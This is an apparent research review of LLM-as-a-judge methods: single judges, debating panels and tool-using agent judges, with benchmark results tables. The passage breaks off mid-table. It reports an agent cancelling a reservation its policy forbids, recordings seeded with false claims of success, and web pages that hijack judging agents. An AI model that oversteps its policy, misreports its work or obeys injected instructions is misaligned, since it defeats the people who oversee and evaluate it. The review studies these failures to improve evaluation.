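*Beyond Consensus* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such roles directly. A strict judge and a lenient judge scored Korean essays and English news summaries from 1 to 5, then read each other's scores and reasons and revised their own over four rounds. The final score was the average of the two. Results are averaged over six judge models, and a lower error means scores closer to human scores.

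| | Error, essays | Error, summaries | Average essay score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human raters | – | – | 3.49 |
| Single judge | 0.64 | 0.68 | 3.35 |
| Two neutral judges, debating | 0.73 | 0.69 | 3.25 |
| Strict and lenient judges, debating | 0.94 | 0.81 | 2.90 |
| Strict judge alone | 0.97 | 0.88 | 2.73 |

The lenient judge was meant to balance the strict one, but the strict view dominated. Giving both judges the same neutral role recovered most of the lost accuracy, so the roles had reduced accuracy more than the discussion had.

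ChatEval, in contrast, found that different roles were essential. Differences between the tasks may explain some of the conflict. ChatEval's main test asked which of two answers was better, and a judge that marks both down equally still picks the same winner. On a 1-to-5 scale, the same harshness makes every score wrong. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Song and colleagues found that the strict–lenient debate also ranked the essays and summaries less accurately.

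Judges also conform. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, models this with equations that physicists use for magnets. In simplified form, for a choice between answers A and B:

next m = tanh(a × m + b)

Here m is the balance of opinion, from −1 if every judge picks B to +1 if every judge picks A, and b is each judge's own slight lean towards A. Conformity, a, increases with the number of other judges each judge can see and decreases with the randomness in its answers. Suppose b is 0.05, so that judges working alone pick A 52.5% of the time. If a is 0.5, discussion raises this share to about 55%, where it stays. If a is 3, the share rises to 60%, 78% and then 97% over three rounds. The behaviour changes when a passes 1, although the change is gradual in a small panel.

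Okawa tested this with six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 that compared MT-Bench answers. When their outputs had little randomness, a modest initial bias became a shared verdict within one or two rounds, and agreement with humans fell. More randomness made the panel more resistant to this lock-in. Okawa's model predicts the strongest lock-in when randomness is turned off, which researchers often do to make results reproducible, as Chan and colleagues and Song and colleagues did.

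### Can better panels avoid these problems?

Defenders of panels can answer that these are faults of particular designs. *Stance Entropy and Judge Evaluation in Multi-Agent Debates* (2026), for example, proposes stopping a debate according to how divided the agents are, rather than after a fixed number of rounds. It measures division by entropy, which is 0.97 bits when five agents split three to two and zero when they all agree. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) uses a similar agreement score to save computation, but states that its rule "does not improve an answer by itself". Stopping early should limit the damage when errors grow with each round, as they generally did for Song and colleagues, but it can't undo harm done in the first round, such as Ma and colleagues found. A rule that waits for agreement may also stop the debate just when a biased consensus has formed.

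*Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains a model to decide when to stop the debate and how to settle the question. The trained model generally beat voting and an untrained judge on reasoning problems with known answers. It is unclear whether the model would also help on essays or open-ended replies, where it has no such answers to learn from.

Stronger judges might also resist pressure better. DeepSeek-V3 was among the strongest models Ma and colleagues tested, yet its position consistency on MT-Bench fell from 82.1% to 71.5% when it debated itself. But all the models in these experiments are well behind the current best, so the results are weak evidence of how a panel of today's strongest models would behave.

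The evidence on diversity is mixed. Okawa found that groups combining GPT-4.1, Llama and DeepSeek reached weaker biased consensus than groups of one model, but on an artificial two-option task. In the judging task, Okawa mixed randomness settings rather than models, which reduced bias and raised accuracy. When Song and colleagues gave the strict and lenient roles to different models, no pair beat the best single judge. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes. The most correlated pair in Kohli's panel was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60, while the two OpenAI models correlated at 0.44. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that the choice of panel members changed 18.5% of pairwise outcomes relative to a panel balanced across model families, partly because judges favoured their own family.

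A third proposal is to have judges commit to a verdict before seeing any others. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) supports this, since seven of its eight judges gave lower scores when the prompt included information from an earlier evaluation. But the judges in the experiments by Song and colleagues and by Okawa already formed their first opinions independently, and discussion still made their judgments less accurate. Hiding the scores and sharing only the reasons didn't help Song's judges, whose error on essays rose from 0.94 to 1.04. Independence protects a panel most reliably if the system skips the discussion and treats the first verdicts as votes.

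Changing the critic's instructions is a more direct remedy. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) assigns each debater an answer to defend, but tells it to look for decisive errors on either side and adopt valid points from its opponent. A separate judge then decides, and is instructed to favour verified quotations and tests that could overturn the result. This addresses the weakness in Ma's critic and makes good arguments more likely to outweigh bad ones.

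None of these changes can correct a mistake that every judge makes and that nothing in the material exposes. *JuryProbe* (2026) therefore treats agreement as a possible warning sign. It estimates how often a panel's members miss the same false claims. When the risk of shared misses is high, it sends claims the panel has accepted to a verifier that checks them against evidence.

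## The case for keeping a single judge

Defenders of the single judge argue that the extra steps agents and panels add to a judgment are often wasted. If the question, answer and rubric contain everything needed for the verdict, an agent has no more information to gather. A well-trained or well-prompted model can read them once and reach the same verdict for less money.

A single judge also has fewer chances to go wrong. You et al. list several ways an agent's extra steps can fail. The agent may check the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and a web page may contain instructions that hijack it. If an agent needs five steps, gets each one right 97% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will get all five right only about 86% of the time.

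None of this counts against auditing agents, because a single judge can't elicit new behaviour.

### Judges that reason before they answer

The best single judges work through a task before giving a verdict. *RM-R1* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains judges called reasoning reward models. Given a question and two answers, the model first classifies the task as "chat" or "reasoning". For chat, it writes a weighted rubric for that particular question and explains its choices. For reasoning tasks, such as maths and code, it works out its own solution. It then compares the two answers against the rubric or solution and picks the better one.

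The model first learned to imitate reasoning written by stronger models, such as OpenAI's o3. Reinforcement learning then gave it a reward of +1 when its verdict matched the labelled preference and −1 when it didn't. It is still a single judge because the only evidence it gets is the question and the answers.

Chen and colleagues tested it on RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs that differ by small errors and vary in style. The largest version, with 32 billion parameters, scored 83.9%, compared with 72.5% for GPT-4o. On the maths questions it scored 91.8%, up from 73% for the best earlier model.

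### Five agents against three single judges

The survey by You and colleagues compares three small reasoning reward models with five judges it classifies as agents. One of the five, Multi-Agent Verification, is what this report calls a judge panel. Every test item is a pair of answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| Judge | Type | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
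| TIR-Judge | Agent | 89.1 | 83.7 | 66.7 |
| Agentic Reward Modeling | Agent | 87.6 | 64.9 | 51.9 |
| Multi-Agent Verification | Panel | 82.9 | 66.9 | 44.8 |
| VerifiAgent | Agent | 68.9 | 60.4 | 45.5 |
| Themis | Agent | 52.0 | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | Single | 86.0 | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RRM | Single | 82.2 | 70.4 | 67.0 |
| RM-R1 | Single | 80.1 | 72.4 | 67.7 |

You et al. conclude that there is "no uniform agentic advantage". On JudgeBench, the best single judge narrowly beat the best agent. On RM-Bench, one agent, TIR-Judge, led the single judges by about 10 points, but the other four agents scored below them.

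The table's JudgeBench score of 66.7 for TIR-Judge looks wrong. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained this 8-billion-parameter model to write and run Python while it judges, and they report a score of 72.0 in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*. Their RewardBench and RM-Bench results match the survey's. With the 72.0 figure, TIR-Judge beats all three single judges on all three benchmarks.

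The four weaker agents may also look worse than they are. The survey took the scores of TIR-Judge and the three single judges from published tables, but the other scores appear to come from its own reproductions. Two of the four score below 50% on JudgeBench, perhaps because they often gave both answers the same rating and the scoring counted ties as errors.

The base models also differ, and that seems to matter more than the type of judge. Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with no special training as a judge. When it compared two answers side by side, it scored 87.0, 77.9 and 67.5 on the three benchmarks, matching or beating the specially trained single judges in the table on nearly every score. VerifiAgent and Multi-Agent Verification both ran on Qwen3-8B in the survey and scored lower on all three. The comparison is rough because the two papers used different settings. When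 Qwen3-8B scored each answer separately, Multi-Agent Verification beat it on RewardBench but not on the other two benchmarks.

Larger single judges match TIR-Judge. In tests by Xu and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter versions of RM-R1 and RRM scored 78.4 and 76.0 on JudgeBench, and both slightly beat TIR-Judge on RM-Bench. But a model four times the size costs more to run. Xu and colleagues also found that TIR-Judge was no slower than the text-only judges they compared it with, because its training favoured short reasoning and few tool calls. Single judges are therefore not cheaper than every agent.

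Better support for the single judge comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave untrained models a code tool. Scores fell on five of six benchmarks for both Qwen3-8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a stronger model from Google. Both improved only on a benchmark of objectively correct answers, by 0.2 and 3.2 points. Training fixed this for TIR-Judge, but it also taught the model when not to use the tool. On safety and general helpfulness questions, TIR-Judge earned full reward only if it gave its verdict without running code. TIR-Judge, the best agent in the survey's comparison, is therefore meant to act as a single judge on those questions. A version trained on the same data without code did slightly better on chat and safety but worse on reasoning and precise instructions.

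### Cheap ways to improve a single judge

Comparing an agent with a single judge is unfair if the judge has a carelessly written prompt. Lail and Markham (2026), in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, tested how much simple changes could improve a judge's performance on RewardBench 2. Each question has four answers, which the judge scores from 1 to 10. The judge is right only if it scores the correct answer higher than the other three.

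A single call to GPT-5.4 per answer got 71.7% of questions right. Adding one sentence about what matters for that kind of question, such as whether the mathematical steps are valid, raised this to 74.7%. Averaging eight scores per answer instead raised it to 81.5%. Both changes together gave 83.6%, and a smaller model with both reached 85.8% at 1.3 times the cost of the original single call. Adding a scored example and a second model to the full-size judge gave 82.6% and cost more than the two simple changes.

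Much of the gain from averaging came from breaking ties, which count as errors on this benchmark. Averaging cut ties from 20.4% of questions to 4.5%. The extra sentence also requires someone to know in advance what kind of question the judge will get. Lail and Markham work at Composo AI, an evaluation company, but they finalized their sentences before collecting any data, so they couldn't tune them to the results.

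Their experiment also complicates the claim that single judges give more repeatable verdicts. Averaging several scores helps because the same model often scores the same answer differently each time. This adds little cost, since the provider charges for the input only once however many scores it returns. Agents can also vary in which checks they run, because the result of an early check can change which ones come next, and unstable plans seem to have hurt the judge on DevAI. But an agent with a clear checklist can be consistent too, as the judge in *SkillForgeBench* was.

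*Judging the Judges*, a study by Sadman Kabir Soumik, compares nine ways of reducing bias in five judges from four companies. In the most successful, "Combined Budget", the judge reasons step by step and scores five criteria before choosing between two answers. The judge then repeats the process with the answers swapped, and the result is a tie if the two verdicts differ. The table shows agreement with human verdicts on 400 comparisons from MT-Bench.

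| Judge | Plain prompt | Combined Budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash cost about $0.001 per evaluation, compared with about $0.015 for Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini's lead over Claude was only six comparisons out of 400, which could easily be due to chance. The result suggests that a cheap judge can match an expensive one, but it is weaker evidence that a cheap judge can do better. These models are from 2025, and current ones may respond differently.

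Part of the improvement again comes from how the method handles ties. Humans declared a tie in 24% of the comparisons, while Flash did so in 4% with the plain prompt and 16% with Combined Budget. Declaring ties hurts accuracy on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better. Combined Budget lowered Llama's accuracy on that set from 66.5% to 53.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 83.5% to 76.5%. Step-by-step reasoning without the swap worked better, raising Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87%. No single method suits every task, so a team has to test its judge on material like its own.

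The strategies also did not remove the largest bias in the study. Four of the five judges strongly preferred answers formatted with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, they chose the formatted answer 73% to 97% of the time, while two human readers chose it 57% of the time. With Combined Budget, this preference hardly changed in Gemini 2.5 Pro and grew slightly in Claude.

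A simple judge can do well even on long recordings of agents at work. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) collected 931 runs of AI agents operating Android phones. Their simple judge reads the instruction, the list of actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots in one prompt. They compared it with five methods that are more specialised, one of which divides the task into smaller goals and checks each against the screenshots.

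Wang and colleagues ran each method on five models, which gave 25 comparisons. The simple judge was significantly more accurate in 15 and significantly less accurate in none. On GPT-5-mini, it used about 3,500 tokens (the chunks of text and image that a model processes) per run, while two of the specialised methods used about 19,000 and 22,000. One of those two was about as accurate as the simple judge (90.6% against 90.8%), so its extra tokens did not make it more accurate. Increasing the number of screenshots from one to 48 did improve accuracy, by between 2 and 7 points.

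This supports putting good evidence from a recording into a single prompt. It doesn't show that a judge could work without access to the phone, because none of the six methods had that access.

### Comparing judges with people fairly

The simple judge's best result was 90.9% agreement with the final human labels, while pairs of human annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time. Annotators settled their disagreements by discussion, so the final labels are more reliable than any one annotator's first opinion. The judge therefore had the easier comparison, and these figures don't show that it is better than a person.

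A simple model shows the size of this effect. Suppose each person's rating is the true quality plus random error, and that error and quality contribute equally to the variance in ratings. Any two people's ratings would then have a correlation of 0.50. Averaging six people's ratings cancels much of the error, so a judge as error-prone as one person would have a correlation of 0.65 with that average. The judge would therefore seem more accurate than a person even though it was equally accurate.

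*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a matched human baseline. It holds out each rater in turn, measures how well that rater agrees with the median of the others' ratings, and pools the results. In the simple model, with averages instead of medians, the held-out person would also score about 0.65, and the judge's apparent advantage would disappear.

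The judge's apparent advantage over humans also disappeared in real data. Six people rated how well 400 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, explained the reason for each change. GPT-4's agreement with the combined ratings, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.75. This looked better than the raters' agreement with one another, which was 0.69, but it was below the matched human baseline of 0.78.

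Comparing a judge with human raters only on disputed items can also make the judge look misleadingly good. On the code summaries that divided human raters most, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the combined rating was 0.41 to 0.45, while the human baseline was close to zero. He and colleagues then put a human in the judge's place and used the other raters' disagreements to select the disputed summaries. That human had an even larger apparent lead than GPT-4-turbo did. Selecting items because certain raters disagreed on them makes those raters look unreliable next to anyone whose ratings weren't used in the selection.

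He et al. used the matched baseline to test whether newer judges had improved on the best single judges from three earlier studies. They tested three recent models (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and two methods that use several agents, CodeVisionary and SE-Jury. In CodeVisionary, several agents score the work and then negotiate. SE-Jury combines verdicts from different judging strategies. The table shows each judge's agreement with the combined human rating.

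| What the judge rates | Matched human | Earlier single judge | Best of the three recent models | CodeVisionary | SE-Jury |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Java summaries: content | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Java summaries: conciseness | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.53 | −0.19 |
| Java summaries: fluency | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Python summaries: content | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
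| Python summaries: conciseness | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.55 | −0.24 |
| Python summaries: fluency | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.34 |
| Commit messages: what changed | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Commit messages: why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.37 | −0.04 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.52 | 0.46 |

No newer judge beat the earlier single judges on more than four of the nine measures. But the earlier judges had an advantage, because each was the best of several that its original study had tried on the same items. The newer judges also used prompts written for older models.

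Code readability is the clear exception. Both multi-agent methods did much better there than any of the three recent models, and did not differ significantly from the human baseline. But the test has only 124 pieces of code, and agreement among the nine students who rated them was just 0.23.

The comparison also disadvantages the multi-agent methods, which ran on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini because they needed more than ten rounds of calls per item. He and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4-mini alone, using a separate score for closeness to individual human ratings. CodeVisionary beat the model alone on six of the nine measures and SE-Jury did on four, though many of the differences were small. Using several agents can therefore improve on a single model, but it costs much more and the gain depends heavily on what they are rating. The results support using a single judge by default for work like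 this, but they don't show that it can replace a human rater.

### What fixed pairs of answers leave out

Advocates of agent judges, including You and colleagues, reply that fixed pairs of answers only partly test an agent's skill at finding evidence. RewardBench, for example, has no files for an agent to open. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) also describes it as close to saturation, with little room left for higher scores. A high score on fixed pairs may not predict how well a judge selects new answers or helps train another model.

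Agents do better where a judge can inspect something outside the text, as on *AJ-Bench* and DevAI.

Tools can also help with ordinary text answers. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that they helped judges most on advanced coding answers, helped on long factual answers too, and had mixed results on advanced maths. It also reports that the tools add cost and complexity, and don't suit every use.

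A single judge sometimes can't reliably use the information it needs even when all of it is in the text. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the user asks for a letter entirely in capitals that contains the letter O at least 40 times. Plain Qwen3-8B counted 23 Os in the first answer and 20 in the second, and chose the second. TIR-Judge ran a short program, which counted 58 and 60 and showed that only the first answer was all in capitals, and it chose the first.

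You et al. suggest starting with a light assessment and bringing in tools, other agents or people when the evidence is weak. That requires some sign that the first verdict is doubtful. Lail and Markham tried a similar scheme, in which a cheap model passed doubtful cases to a larger one, and used the spread of the cheap model's eight scores to identify those cases. The spread was only a little better than chance at separating wrong verdicts from right ones, and none of their versions beat the simpler method of averaging scores and adding one sentence to the prompt. A judge that lacks a decisive fact may also give the same wrong score eight times, and the spread would not reveal the error.

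## Is it the agent or the extra evidence that improves the verdict?

An agent judge that beats a single LLM judge has usually had access to more evidence, used more computation and made more model calls, and it sometimes runs on a stronger model. Any of these differences could explain its better verdicts.

Suppose a single judge is right about 70 of 100 finished tasks and an agent judge is right about 84. The agent may have done better because it opened files that the single judge never saw. Or the decisive facts may have been in the transcript that both judges read, and the agent noticed them because it reasoned for longer. The agent may also run on a newer model that would have done as well without tools. Or the gain may come from making more calls. If a judge is right 70% of the time and its errors vary at random from one call to the next, a majority vote of five calls is right 84% of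 the time.

Earlier comparisons only partly separate these explanations. Both judges on DevAI ran on GPT-4o, which rules out a difference in model but leaves the other three explanations open. *AJ-Bench* found a gain of about 13 points from tools with the model held fixed, but it did not give the judges equal computation. Raising GPT-5-mini's reasoning effort from low to medium increased the agent's F1 score from 72 to 76, but raising it to high reduced the score to 74. *AJ-Bench* did not test the same increases on GPT-5-mini without tools.

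### The same episodes scored four ways

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) uses tau2-bench, a test in which a customer-service agent talks to a simulated customer and can change a company's database. A written policy defines which changes the agent may make. In one episode, an airline customer asks the agent to cancel a reservation that is not eligible for cancellation under the policy. The agent cancels it anyway, and the conversation ends politely.

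Im ran 2,160 episodes and scored each in four ways:

- The benchmark's own scoring compares the final database and the agent's actions with a correct answer.
- A single judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the transcript, including the tool calls.
- The same judge reads the transcript and the policy.
- A simple rule, with no model, checks whether the task called for a change to the database and whether one happened.

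The single judge passed the cancellation. The benchmark's scoring failed it, and the rule labelled it a forbidden change.

The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when it scored an episode twice, but it agreed with the benchmark's scoring on only 56.2% of episodes. A judge that passed everything would have agreed on 53.4%. Cohen's kappa, calculated from the published counts, is about 0.07. Nearly all of the judge's errors were false passes, and it passed 929 of the 1,007 episodes that the benchmark failed. Calling this judge more times would hardly help, because it repeats nearly all of its mistakes.

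The benchmark's scoring can also be wrong, so two people labelled a sample of 120 episodes. The benchmark agreed with them on whether the agent had handled the task correctly in an estimated 82% of episodes, the rule in 77% and the judge in 58%. Answering "yes" every time would have agreed with them in 57%.

The sample included 11 forbidden changes. Im also gave the sample to two stronger models, this time without shortening any transcripts.

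| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct episodes failed (of 55) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | 0 | 40 |
| Simple rule | 0 | 2 |
| Benchmark's scoring | 0 | 9 |

Extra evidence helps only if the judge can apply it. The judges could see the tool call that cancelled the reservation, but not the policy that the call violated. Adding the policy did not help the two weaker models, and it made GPT-5.6 Sol, a much newer reasoning model, so strict that it rejected most of the good work along with the bad.

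Using a stronger model made a large difference by itself. Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people about task correctness in 74% of episodes, compared with 60% for GPT-4.1 mini on the same full transcripts. Tools added about as many points on *AJ-Bench*, although the two studies use different measures.

The human labels have limits. The two annotators were Im and a colleague, and even after discussing the criteria, they agreed only modestly about whether an agent had followed the policy (kappa of 0.31).

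### Checks that need no model

The rule caught all 11 forbidden changes, but Im's definition guaranteed this result. Im counted an episode as a forbidden change if people thought the decision to change the database was wrong and the answer key called for no change. The rule flags every change that the answer key does not call for.

A fairer test is the 53 episodes in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database, including by not making a change it should have made. The rule caught 24 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy caught 34, and the benchmark's scoring caught 40. In 25 of the 29 episodes the rule missed, the task called for a change and the agent made one, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. An agent that cancelled the wrong customer's reservation could therefore pass the rule.

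The rule also used information from the answer key that no judge received, namely whether each task called for a change. Im suggests that a company could write this down in advance for each type of request. That would work for types that should always or never lead to a change. But an airline allows some cancellations and refuses others, so the type of request would not have been enough to settle the example above. Someone would also have to turn the policy's conditions into rules.

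Even so, such checks are a useful third option alongside single judges and agent judges, because they cost almost nothing to run and always give the same verdict on the same facts.

A program can also make the final decision after an agent has gathered the evidence. *FactReview* (2026) tested this in a system that checks the claims in scientific papers. The test kept the claims and evidence fixed but replaced the program with a language model that was given the full decision rules. The rate of false support, meaning claims the system wrongly accepted, rose from 6.8% to 12.4%, and the share of known issues it found fell from 76.4% to 71.3%.

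### Giving a judge the correct answer

If judges made mistakes only because they lacked information, a judge given the correct answer should do very well. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 3,808 workplace requests, each of which requires several tool calls in a suitable order. Each request came in three levels of difficulty. The harder versions were worded more vaguely, but the correct calls stayed the same.

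Five models wrote tool calls for these requests, and six judges scored the calls on criteria such as whether the model chose the right tools. The judges saw the request, the available tools and the model's calls, with or without the correct calls. A program produced the reference scores by comparing the model's calls with the correct ones. The table shows how closely each judge's scores matched the program's, averaged over the five models, where 100% is a perfect match.

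| Judge | Easy, no answer | Easy, with answer | Hard, no answer | Hard, with answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 90.6% | 92.3% | 78.3% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 90.4% | 91.4% | 78.1% | 82.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 89.6% | 86.5% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 90.7% | 89.8% | 78.9% | 80.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.0% | 88.4% | 79.7% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.7% | 85.1% | 78.7% | 78.0% |

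Without the answer, all six judges scored between 78% and 80% on the hard requests, although they ranged from a small open model to some of the strongest commercial models of the time. More computation didn't help either. Turning QwQ-32B's reasoning on or off changed its results by at most 0.3 points, and a jury of all six judges did no better than its best member.

Part of this plateau comes from the prompt, which told judges that didn't have the answer to give full marks by default. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to half marks, scores on hard requests rose by 1 point or less for calls by the three strongest models and by 4 to 6 points for calls by the two weakest.

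Seeing the correct answer helped five of the six judges on hard requests, but it made four of them worse on easy ones. Verma and colleagues think the strongest judges followed the answer's order too closely and marked down calls that would have worked equally well in another order. The reference program also marks down a different order, so this explanation holds only if the judges did so more harshly than the program.

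A further test casts doubt on whether extra evidence improves the verdict. On one model's calls for hard requests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78.9% when given the correct answer, 78.9% when given the answer to an unrelated request, and 84.6% when given no answer. Having an answer seems to have changed its marking more than the answer's content did.

The wording of the prompt may be a fifth difference between agent judges and single judges. Asking one judge to score each criterion separately, rather than give a free-form assessment, added 4.8 to 6.5 points. Another judge gained less overall and had a slight loss on hard requests.

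### A single judge compared with three experts

The single judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) did much better than the one in Im's main experiment. The benchmark tests assistants that work from photos and screenshots, for example by reading an event poster and adding the event to a calendar. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the whole conversation and every tool call with its result. To pass, a run had to meet five criteria, including accurate information and no unwanted side effects. A program separately compared the changes in the database with the expected ones.

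On 100 runs, the judge matched the majority verdict of three experts 86% of the time, with a kappa of 0.71, compared with an average of 0.78 between pairs of experts. It wrongly passed 2 of 56 failures and wrongly failed 12 of 44 successes. Im's judge tended to make the opposite error, passing runs that had failed.

Both judges could read the tool calls, so access to them cannot explain why one was strict and the other lenient. The two studies used different models, criteria and tasks. The agreement figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 partly for its high agreement with experts.

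### Changing the evidence but not the model

The clearest evidence comes from studies that keep the model fixed and change what it is shown. *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026) took recordings of finished agent runs and hid part of each one by merging several steps into one, concealing work the agent had handed to another agent, or cutting earlier history. The same model then judged each run again.

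When parts of the recording were hidden, between 20% and 31% of the verdicts that had been right with the full recording became wrong or unusable. Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of these lost verdicts.

Some of that recovery was probably noise. In a smaller test with two models, asking again with the same incomplete recording recovered 23% to 33% of lost verdicts. Restoring the names of the hidden actions without their details recovered 34% to 54%, and restoring everything recovered 74% to 83%. The missing details therefore mattered much more than another attempt.

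More deliberation did not substitute for extra evidence. In one procedure, the judge reviewed its own verdict without new evidence. After the researchers combined steps, this procedure gave no verdict in 40% of the cases it had previously judged correctly, compared with 24% for the same procedure without the review. Its rate of wrong verdicts was only about one percentage point lower.

Another procedure let the judge request the hidden steps. It still lost 25% of its correct verdicts when steps were folded together, while a plain single judge lost 16%. The comparison is rough because each procedure started from a different set of correct verdicts, but it suggests that letting a judge fetch evidence helps less than putting it in the prompt.

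Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, compared single LLM judges with agent judges on recordings of a personal assistant at work. They planted faults in some recordings, such as a false claim of success, and paired each faulty recording with a clean version. All the judges ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column is Youden's J, which is recall minus the false-positive rate.

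| Judge | Full recording in the prompt? | Faults found | False alarms | Youden's J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autorubric (single judge) | No | 51% | 68% | −0.17 |
| Autorubric | Yes | 84% | 13% | 0.71 |
| Gandalf (agent judge) | No | 52% | 43% | 0.09 |
| Gandalf | Yes | 74% | 7% | 0.67 |
| SAURON (agent judge) | No, but it can search the recording | 97% | 2% | 0.95 |

The single judge went from worse than useless to slightly better than Gandalf when it was given the recording. Gandalf is an agent that had the recording and could also inspect the assistant's files and data. On these faults, adding the recording made far more difference than choosing between a single judge and that agent.

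SAURON, the researchers' own system, did better still. One model investigates and makes claims, and a separate step checks each claim against its source before the claim can support a verdict. Some of SAURON's lead over Autorubric may come from extra evidence, because Autorubric apparently could not see the final files and data. Gandalf could see them, so the 0.28 gap between Gandalf and SAURON more likely reflects how an agent uses the evidence it has.

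Sanayei and colleagues also removed parts of SAURON to see which ones mattered. Its F1 score fell by 0.15 without access to the recording and by 0.03 without the checks on claims. When they put the whole recording in the prompt so that SAURON didn't have to search it, the score rose by 0.01 and the cost tripled. Letting SAURON choose what to read therefore saved money but did not improve its verdicts.

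Evidence can also be recorded but never reach the judge. In another part of his study, Im had a model check each database change before the agent could make it. The checker saw only the first 800 characters of each message. In one episode the order's status appeared at character 950, and the checker rejected a valid change five times.

These results suggest that most of an agent judge's advantage comes from the extra evidence when the single judge lacks the decisive fact. It is less clear what an agent adds when both judges have that fact, because Gandalf did slightly worse than a single judge and SAURON did much better.

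### An experiment to separate the causes

No published study appears to have given a single judge the evidence an agent collected and also given the judge and the agent equal computation. SAURON with the whole recording in its prompt comes close to meeting the evidence condition, but it is still an agent and cost three times as much to run.

A better experiment would have three judges assess every case, all using the same model and the same total budget. The decisive fact would be in the transcript in half the cases, and only in a file, a database or a web page in the rest.

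| Judge | Evidence | Use of the budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcript judge | The transcript | Longer reasoning or repeated verdicts |
| Supplied judge | The transcript and whatever the agent judge collected | The same, after paying for the cost of collection |
| Agent judge | The transcript and tools | Gathering evidence and reaching a verdict |

If evidence explains the agent's advantage, the agent judge should beat the transcript judge only when the transcript lacks the fact, and the supplied judge should match the agent. If the agent also beats the supplied judge, working through the checks step by step has some value of its own. If the transcript judge catches up on cases where the transcript contains the fact, the advantage agents have shown there probably came from their larger budgets.

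The judge supplied with the agent's evidence should get the raw files and tool outputs without the agent's comments, or it could copy the agent's conclusion. Even the choice of files may hint at what the agent suspected. To control for this, the researchers could also give some supplied judges a random selection of files.

Cases should come in pairs, one success and one failure that differ in a single fact, so that a judge that always gives the same answer scores 50%. If a case can be judged with a simple rule, that rule should be tested too.

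The experiment would also need to be fairly large. Suppose the first judge is right and the second wrong in 10% of cases, and the reverse happens in 5%. Detecting that five-point difference in accuracy with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, takes about 470 cases of each kind.

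## Biases and errors of agent evaluators

An evaluator that opens files and runs checks still depends on a language model to interpret what it finds, so the model's biases can still affect its judgments. The agent also chooses what to check, which can lead to errors that a single judge can't make. Of the biases that come from the model, self-preference matters most for safety work, because AI developers often use their own models to audit their own models.

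### Separating self-preference from quality

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. Twenty models answered the same 100 questions. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. In one such pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking both advised soaking a showerhead in a bag of vinegar.

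Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones from other models, with each pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often it chose its own answer both times. As a baseline, they measured how often the same judge chose a designated answer both times when neither was its own. Self-preference is the first rate minus the second. The last column below shows the results of a separate test of judging ability, which used pairs of answers at least 2.5 points apart.

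| Judge | Chose its own answer | Baseline | Self-preference | Picked the clearly better answer |
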